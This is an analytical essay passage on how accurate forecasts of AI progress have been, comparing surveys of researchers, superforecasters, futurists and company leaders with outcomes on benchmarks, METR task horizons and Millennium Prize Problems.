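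Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, but they describe two differences in how they asked the questions. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. The second difference seems more important to me than the first only if people answer the general question by picturing its hardest case, which is easier with a job than with "every task".

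A respondent who gives machines an even chance of doing every task by 2047 should give them at least an even chance of doing every occupation by then. At least one of the two dates is therefore decades away from what the researchers would say if they compared their own answers. A score for either date would reflect the wording of the question as well as the researchers' foresight.

Adamczewski combined the answers to the two questions and got a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found that people report the earlier date, for tasks, far more often than the later one. A combined figure makes selective quoting harder, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the answers. The researchers also disagree too much about occupations for a single date to represent their views. For the years 2080 and 2100, one large group puts the chance of full automation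 near zero and another puts it near certainty. Earlier analyses averaged the researchers' probabilities, and that average doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

The dates for specific tasks were much steadier, moving closer by one year on average for the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This is partly because a date eight years away cannot move 13 years closer. Wording also affects forecasts for specific tasks. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had to name a year gave AI an even chance of producing a Top 40 song within ten years, while those who had to give a probability for ten years said 27.5%. But when Levermore checked ten of the tasks, asking for a probability produced a later forecast for only five, an earlier one for two and no difference for three.

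### Famous open problems in mathematics

The researchers were badly wrong about famous unsolved problems in mathematics, which are among the most specific tasks in the surveys. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving such a problem, for example one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers a million dollars for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026.

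A panel of 339 experts was more optimistic a year later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem within a year of that report. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof by an internal system that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and it comes with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The company had set the system to work on all six remaining problems, with as many as 10,000 agents running at once for about 88 hours. Even people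 who knew the system did not forecast the result days ahead. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. He released no conventional paper, only a 17-million-line proof in Lean (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). By Alpöge's account, he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

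That division of labour could affect how a forecast is scored. The expert panel's question covered substantial assistance from AI, so either proof is enough to resolve it as a yes. The Navier–Stokes proof also meets a forecast that AI would solve a problem by itself, but it is harder to say whether the Riemann proof does.

The two groups of forecasters missed by different amounts. The researchers' median forecast was about three decades away, but the event took 21 months. The panel's 60% forecast for 2040 has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score doesn't reflect how early the event came. If the median expert assumed a constant yearly chance of a solution until one was found, 60% over 15 years implies about 6% a year. A solution in the first year would then have been a considerable surprise, though not impossible.

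In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an achievement nobody can date. They distinguished achievements that need "grind", which more work and money will reliably produce, from those that need insight. A manager can estimate how long grind will take, but nobody can tell how far away the missing idea is for an unsolved problem. They would have put very wide error bars on any predicted date for a proof, and they would have been right to do so.

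OpenAI's run makes their distinction harder to apply. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours looks a lot like grind, but it produced what people would have called insight. Researchers in 2024 may have been right that the problem needed new ideas and still missed the date, because they did not foresee that a company could soon search for new ideas by running more copies of a model.

### Specificity, lead time and definition

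A clear definition does not make an event easier to date. The Riemann hypothesis was a very clearly defined target, since its exact statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had checked it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved precisely that statement, and that several separate programs then checked the proof. Forecasts of a proof can therefore be resolved without argument, but forecasters were no better able to predict when it would come.

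Clear definitions make errors visible. People can still defend the Dartmouth organisers' forecast because its wording allows several readings, but that defence isn't available for the researchers' forecast of 2054. People who compare only forecasts they can score clearly will therefore catch a larger share of the misses on specific tasks than of those on general ability.

The claim that specific forecasts have scored better than general ones is doubtful if it refers to Brier scores. The researchers surveyed in 2016 put machines that could do every task 45 years away, so they must have given them only a small chance of arriving by early 2022. If that chance was 5%, their general forecast scores 0.0025 for that date, far better than their 0.19 on the 32 tasks, because the general question was easy. The task forecasts are more useful despite the worse score, since they could easily have been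 too high or too low and still got the total number of tasks achieved about right.

How far ahead the researchers were forecasting explains more of the record than how precisely the tasks were defined. Levermore tested their forecasts over five and a half years, on a list that included many tasks that existing systems could already partly do. The publishable theorems and the Millennium Prize Problems were just as specific, but they were among the few tasks that respondents to the 2023 survey put more than ten years away, and the dates given for them failed. This is consistent with research cited by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that experts judge better when problems recur, can be broken into parts and provide feedback. Researchers get that feedback when they see speech recognition improve every year, but they get none on a guess about when a machine will settle a 160-year-old conjecture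 until it happens.

A short lead time does not guarantee an accurate forecast, as *Life*'s deadline for Minsky's machine and OpenAI's surprise at its own result both show. Forecasts seem to do better when forecasters can see how far current systems are from the target, which is more often possible when the target is specific and close. The surveys can't fully separate the effects of specificity and lead time, because nearly all their general questions have distant dates. The 2023 survey has one general forecast with a short lead time, a 10% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2027, but a single 10% forecast will prove little whichever way it resolves.

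## Researchers, superforecasters, company leaders and outsiders

If forecasts are better when the forecaster can see how far current systems are from a target, the people who build those systems should have an advantage. An often-cited finding that they have none comes from a misread spreadsheet. In a 2012 study of old AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' dates for human-level AI were indistinguishable from everyone else's, and they concluded that there seems to be no such thing as an AI expert on this question.

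### The column that did not list experts

Armstrong and Sotala's database recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date. Some reasoned from causes, some extended a trend and some relied on a philosophical argument. Forecasts that rested on an expert's standing instead of stated reasons were labeled "expert authority". In 2016 Katja Grace explained on the AI Impacts blog that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken this label to mean that the forecaster was an expert. The public data contain no column identifying experts, but 62 of the 95 forecasts have the "expert authority" label, which matches the number of experts in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

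The label is a poor guide to expertise. AI researchers who gave reasons for a date, such as the theorist Marcus Hutter, were counted as non-experts. Journalists who passed on a researcher's opinion were counted as experts, including Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article that quoted Minsky. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil, Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups because they had made several forecasts and explained only some of them.

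Armstrong then compared the forecasters by occupation. The table separates researchers who work directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad, humanlike ability, from other AI researchers:

| Forecasters | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
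| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups seem to differ, but Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and with 95 forecasts split among four groups, a few people can change a group's percentage a lot. The order may also reflect self-selection, since people who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it.

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Even if the original finding had been right, experts and outsiders might have agreed because both were well informed, because both were poorly informed, or because the outsiders had copied the experts. The corrected figures show that AGI researchers expect human-level AI sooner than other people do, but nobody can yet say which group's forecasts are more accurate.

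### Futurists' grades

Futurists' dates for human-level AI look much like those of AGI researchers, but futurists have also made many other forecasts, and a lot of those can now be checked. Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded the well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia whose predictions were old enough and clear enough to assess. All of them did badly. He put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon's at 10%.

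Kurzweil's supporters often credit him with 86% accuracy, which counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", or off by a year or two. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that one such supporter had cited, using the version online at the time, and got 7%. Volunteers who graded one of Kurzweil's books for a study by Armstrong and colleagues thought it had done surprisingly well. These graders did not all assess the same predictions, but the wide range of results suggests that a futurist's score depends heavily on how generous the grader is with vague wording and near misses.

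Luu's account of why the predictions failed is more useful than the percentages. In 2001 Kurzweil forecast that within ten years medical advances would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. He put the current gain at "almost a half a year every year", when it was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and assumed it would accelerate. He also forecast that computers would improve at an ever faster exponential rate, based on the shape of the curve and without looking at what was producing it. Chip engineers at the time expected the recent rapid gains in speed to end soon, and Luu remembers lecturers explaining why to undergraduates.

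Luu thinks the better forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes. His main example is Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google and whose predictions came true about half the time. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, but largely by taking the other side of rash bets, a low-risk way to build a record. Luu chose these people from memory after every futurist on the list had failed. He may have forgotten other programmers whose predictions were wrong, so the contrast is consistent with the idea that knowledge helps but does not test it.

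### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the same open questions to different groups between June and October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, who forecast events in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that then happened:

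| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

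The experts did better on all four, though they also considered each result unlikely. They had expected olympiad gold in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, but it came five years earlier. The experts had given that result an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, for Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95. Both scores are very poor, even though the experts had rated the result almost four times as likely.

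Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The overall scores were even partly because the experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

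In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. AI experts may have known more about AI, or specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own field and AI happened to be the one where progress was fast. Four AI results are too few to tell which explanation is right, especially since most of them depend on the same improvements in language models.

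Individual members of both groups also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change, and predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would still have been useless for the four AI results. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

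Outsiders did much worse. The institute also put questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile on a normal curve. General forecasting skill and specialist knowledge therefore both seem useful, though we can't tell from this tournament which is more so.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. An AI expert's better forecast for MATH is therefore little reason to prefer that expert's estimate of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, both groups will have thought the outcome unlikely, superforecasters more so, as with the olympiad question.

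### Two contests on benchmark scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had begun a smaller contest a year earlier. In August 2021 his group offered a $5,000 prize pool for each of four benchmarks, and forecasters on the platform Hypermind estimated the best score any AI system would reach by the end of June in each of the next four years. For 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual scores were 50.3% and 68%. Progress was slower than the forecasters had expected on a benchmark that tests whether image recognition still works on images that have been deliberately tampered with.

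The MATH forecast looks like one of the worst misses on record because Google's model Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. If the question had closed one day earlier, the same forecast would have been too high rather than too low.

The forecasters were still partly at fault, because 50.3% was far outside the range of scores they had considered plausible. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, so Steinhardt also looked at a forecast he had commissioned separately, for about $2,500, from a respected group whose software had no such limit. That group had been asked about 2026, four years later, and 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast.

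Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He had been surprised himself that they expected scores over 50% on the MATH benchmark by 2025. When his group released it, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast AI results on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks for June 2023. The actual results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell comfortably within his range. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranks the combined Metaculus forecast first, slightly ahead of Steinhardt's own. The AI experts from the 2022 tournament come next, followed by its superforecasters and then the Hypermind forecasters.

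The lower half of that ranking was provisional. The tournament had asked about scores in 2024, not 2023, so Steinhardt judged its participants partly by whether Metaculus expected the 2024 scores to exceed their ranges. The experts also did better than the superforecasters when the later results came in.

Steinhardt suggests two reasons why experts looked worse in 2022 and better in 2023. His first impression of them came from casual conversations, while the tournament had asked for numbers and offered a small reward for accuracy. He thinks the extra effort probably helped, and that experts who bother to register forecasts are more likely to be right.

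Timing also mattered. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters thought a score above 55% on MATH in 2024 was very unlikely because they had not taken account of Minerva, which experts may simply have heard about sooner. Specialists can also see when a forecast conflicts with published work. In 2022, the Hypermind median forecast for MMLU a year later was 72.5%, but Steinhardt calculated that combining the methods of two published models would already give 74.2%.

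Metaculus did well in Steinhardt's comparison, which covered only two benchmarks. Javier Prieto's analysis for Open Philanthropy of the 69 resolved questions in its AI tournament found weaker results. He used a score that gives zero to a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The Metaculus forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 70% of them scored above zero. Either the prize money had not produced especially good forecasts or the questions were unusually hard. Crowds do much better in other areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which events happened about as often as forecasting platforms had predicted, though with systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas.

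Prieto found that Metaculus forecasters had no overall tendency to expect too much or too little AI progress, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. They underestimated benchmark scores, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of new papers in certain AI subfields. They perhaps also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies.

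The overestimates are hard to interpret. Some of the computing questions concerned a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Counts of new papers over six months depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or just after ChatGPT's release, so they provide little evidence about the years since.

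The Metaculus forecasts did not improve with more forecasters or shorter time horizons. Prieto found no clear difference in accuracy between questions that closed less than a year before the answer was known and those that closed about two years before. Researchers' forecasts for decades ahead have been far worse than their forecasts for a few years ahead, but the difference between one year and two seems too small to matter much.

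### The groups since 2025

Todd compared the groups again in October 2026, using forecasts from about the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The overestimates came mostly from company leaders, and Todd thought they were small. Reading a company leader's "in six months" as "in six to eighteen months" would have been quite accurate.

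Much of his evidence comes from the expert panel that Murphy and colleagues run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and people from industry, so its results don't describe AI researchers alone. The experts also disagree a great deal, so we can't infer much about someone's forecast from the fact that they are an expert. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between individuals and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

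One of the panel's forecasts proved too low almost immediately. Late in 2025, the median expert expected AI to reach 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five correct answers. Earlier, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast was still much too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

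A less prominent group did better on other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 volunteers, most of whom found it through social media or a newsletter. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks where 1 matches human experts, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts were seven points too high on a software repair benchmark, about thirteen too low on one for ordinary computer use, and twenty too low on one for cybersecurity.

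These volunteers forecast only a year ahead, and many answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. They were also self-selected enthusiasts, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Expecting this so soon does not seem to explain their accuracy, because those who gave later dates did about as well. Following new models closely may have helped more than seniority or any particular long-run view, though the survey did not test this.

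People who follow AI closely can also make large forecasting errors. A specialist in AI forecasting published her predictions for 2026 in mid-January. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that one of them, about the length of software tasks AI could do, already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

The ordering of the groups has also begun to change. In 2022 superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but by spring 2026 they expected faster progress. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the task time horizon, the AI evaluator METR's measure of the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. For eight-hour tasks at 80% success, the median superforecaster named 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. According to the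 institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's eventual importance about twice as much as experts had over nine months. Much of superforecasters' skill lies in revising forecasts when the evidence changes, and this may be making up for their lack of technical knowledge.

Their near-term forecasts were still low. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from a starting point of 1.5. METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

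Todd's ranking comes from a period in which AI progress sped up. In any such period, people who always expect fast progress will do best regardless of what they know, just as the forecast "not by 2020" did well in the decades when human-level AI failed to arrive. Company leaders were optimistic before progress sped up, and they would have looked much worse if it had slowed down. Experts did better than superforecasters, but the same objection applies to that result, though less strongly because the experts were not uniformly optimistic.

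### Dated claims by company leaders

One of the best-known forecasts by a company leader came in March 2025, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger grades this as missed. The anonymous site Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) complains that when the deadline passed, the claim became one about code "at Anthropic". That is a much easier target, since an AI company has its own model and employees who are keen to use it. Todd's rule for company leaders extends the six-month deadline to September 2026, but it can't settle whose code Amodei should be judged on.

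Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* records that in December 2023, before the April 2024 forecast that Marcus criticised, Elon Musk was already predicting AI smarter than any single human in 2025. It also records that by November 2024 he had moved the date to 2026. AI Forecast Ledger counts the 2025 prediction as missed.

If Marcus is right that Musk's August 2026 forecast for the end of 2027 is his earlier forecast with a new date, the deadline moved back by about 24 months while 32 months passed. The event may be getting closer, but at only a quarter of the rate Musk claims. Todd's rule can't count against him yet, because it triples the 20 months between April 2024 and the end of 2025, which gives him until the spring of 2029.

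Sam Altman and OpenAI have one missed forecast and one successful one, both with qualifications. AI Forecast Ledger marks Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed, although there is no agreed test for when software has joined a workforce. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That month, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal. In a later update, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. Whether that is good enough for an intern is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI both chose the goal and judged the result.

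A company's goal is also easier to get right than a forecast about the world, because the company can assign people and computers to reaching it. OpenAI could do this for its own research, but Amodei could not do it for every firm that writes software.

These few claims are a poor sample of what company leaders have said. AI Forecast Ledger chose attention-grabbing predictions, which makes the leaders look unreliable, while Todd chose a period of rapid progress, which makes them look good. Neither source therefore gives a trustworthy success rate.

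### Inside knowledge and incentives

People disagree about whether to use company leaders' forecasts. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, its author said he would neither defer to them nor ignore them completely. One reader wanted to leave them out, just as he would leave out the heads of car companies on questions about cars. He thought the workers and technicians would be a better source, especially off the record, though they would be biased too.

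Inside knowledge can make a forecast much more accurate. One forecaster who took part in both the 2022 tournament and Steinhardt's contest commented that he had withdrawn from the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result "many months before the public". Anyone with that knowledge could have answered almost perfectly. But such knowledge seldom improves public forecasts, because people who have it often have a duty to keep it secret. A company leader can hint at unreleased results, but outsiders can't tell whether the hint is based on real results or is just marketing.

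The incentives that Marcus complains of are also real, and company leaders have so far suffered little for missing dates. But if the bias always runs in the same direction, readers can correct for it, which is the purpose of Todd's rule. A leader who reliably predicts half the time something will actually take is more useful than an honest outsider who makes large errors in either direction. However, nobody has shown that the exaggeration is steady. It seems small in Todd's comparison and large in Musk's series, and leaders may exaggerate more when they are raising money.

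Inside knowledge should help mainly with forecasts for the coming months, because a laboratory knows what its unreleased model can do and roughly what the next one will cost. It knows much less about results that depend on ideas nobody has had yet, as OpenAI's surprise at the Navier–Stokes proof shows. It also has no special knowledge of how other organisations will behave. Amodei could see how much of Anthropic's code its models wrote, but he couldn't see how soon banks or hospitals would use those models to write code.

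## Extrapolated trends and judgement

Chess allows an unusually direct comparison of trend extrapolation and judgement, because people used both to forecast when a computer would become chess champion. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that this would happen within ten years, and they published the forecast in 1958. Chess programs of the time played badly, and there was no series of ratings to extrapolate, since no computer earned a tournament rating until MIT's Mac Hack in 1967. Simon and Newell relied on their sense of how fast the field was moving, which came partly from their own success with a program that proved theorems in logic.

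By the end of the 1980s, chess computers had two decades of ratings. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil observed that the best programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human players hardly improved, and he projected that the programs would overtake them in about 1998. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, about a year before the extrapolated date and thirty years after the date forecast by judgement.

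Ratings suit this kind of forecast well. If one player is D points ahead of another, the stronger player should score this share of the points:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 45 points above an opponent is expected to score about 56% against them, whether they are beginners or masters, so a steady yearly gain in rating means the same thing throughout the series. A program rated 400 points below the champion would be expected to score about 9%, and if it gained 45 rating points a year, it would catch up in about nine years. The champion had a rating on the same scale, so Kurzweil didn't have to guess how good a program would need to be.

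The comparison still favors extrapolation more than it should. Kurzweil was forecasting less than ten years ahead, after Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, had already beaten a grandmaster, while Simon and Newell would have had to forecast forty years ahead. Kurzweil's extrapolation of life expectancy also failed badly. And some people judged computer chess well without a formula. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet.

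### Costs and dates in other technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested extrapolation on a much larger sample, the costs and production of 62 technologies. It fitted six formulas to the data up to some past year and compared their forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. The most accurate was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. A general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate.

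The two laws gave similar forecasts because production also tends to grow exponentially. If cost is proportional to x^(−b), where x is total production, and x grows as e^(gt), then cost falls as e^(−bgt), a fixed percentage each year. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the error, measured in logarithms, grew at a typical rate of 2.5% a year, so the error itself grows faster than the lead time.

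That study compared formulas with one another and left out human judgement. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared the methods directly. It examined nine features of old technology forecasts and found that only method and lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and forecasts with short lead times were more accurate than those with long ones. But expert forecasts had the largest number of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

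Chess fits that description, since Simon and Newell correctly predicted that a computer would become world champion, and Kurzweil was right about the timing. But part of the advantage of extrapolation may come from the choice of target. People can extrapolate a trend only if somebody has measured it, and technologies with measured trends may be easier to forecast by any method.

### Benchmark scores in 2025

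AI Digest ran the survey of 421 volunteers that Epoch AI analysed, and it covered five benchmarks. Three of them have two starting scores because OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering:

| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
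| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |

These are good forecasts of large changes, but they don't cleanly test extrapolation because respondents could use any method. A few dozen explained their answers. On RE-Bench, those near the middle tended to rely on past rates of improvement, while those who gave low answers offered little reasoning, for example calling the number a naive guess. The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, where Epoch AI suspects that many respondents didn't extend the existing trend. They expected the problems to stay hard, or thought that companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

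Some respondents overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified because of a plausible theory. They argued that scores climb quickly once they enter the steep middle part of an S-shaped curve, so they forecast a result close to 90%. The actual result was 80.9%. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on this benchmark, forecasting a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best was 74.5%.

The close match on FrontierMath was partly luck. The median answer before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, the median after it was about 10% too high, and combining the two groups produced 40%. The later respondents also started from OpenAI's own score for o3, but Epoch AI settled the question with its own tests, on which o3 scored at most 18.7%. RE-Bench has a similar problem, because newer models that nobody had tested might have beaten the final score, which came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro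 on five of the seven tasks.

The respondents' uncertainty was about right on the benchmarks. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and about 81% of those ranges did across the five benchmarks, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. With only five outcomes, one more surprise like Cybench could have made the same people look overconfident. They did worse on company revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

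### METR's task time horizon

The most widely used series for forecasting AI agents is METR's task time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates task length to the chance of success, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is:

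P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length t at which (t/h)^b equals one quarter.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers imply that b is about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a 26% chance on an eight-hour task. The horizon measures difficulty, and the AI itself usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. It is also an average over uneven results. On tasks of about GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

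Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months from 2024. METR has found a very similar trend at 80%. The formula for extending either is simple:

Future horizon = current horizon × 2^(m/d)

where m is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months.

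On 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its panel about the horizon at the end of the year. The best published 80% figure was then 1.5 hours. Over the remaining 8.4 months, doubling every seven months would raise it to 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or about 3.4 hours, and doubling every four months would raise it to about 6.4. The experts' median matches the slower trend exactly, and the superforecasters' median was only slightly higher. Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, which is close to the faster trend.

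METR published its 3.1-hour result for Mythos on 8 May. The slower trend would have reached that level at the end of November and the faster one in late August, but the horizon does not really double in under three weeks. METR publishes measurements at irregular intervals, some time after it starts testing a model, and does not measure every model. A forecaster who starts from the latest published number may therefore be using an outdated one.

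METR's newest figures are in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human work week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate for that horizon. If it is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is about seven hours. That would be twice the experts' median and slightly above the result of the four-month trend.

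### The wrong stretch of the series

Both forecasts of the April question extended the same series. They differed by a factor of almost two because they used different parts of it. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times for several periods. Applying each of them to the 1.5-hour figure shows how much the choice matters:

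| Period used | Doubling time | 80% horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate | 210 days | 3.5 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 hours |
| 2025 up to August | 135 days | 5.6 hours |

A trend fitted to a long stretch of data averages out the noise from individual models, but it responds slowly if the rate has changed. A short stretch reveals a change sooner, but two or three unusually good models can look like a trend. Which error is more likely depends on what caused the faster growth and whether that cause will last, and a forecaster can't determine this from the series.

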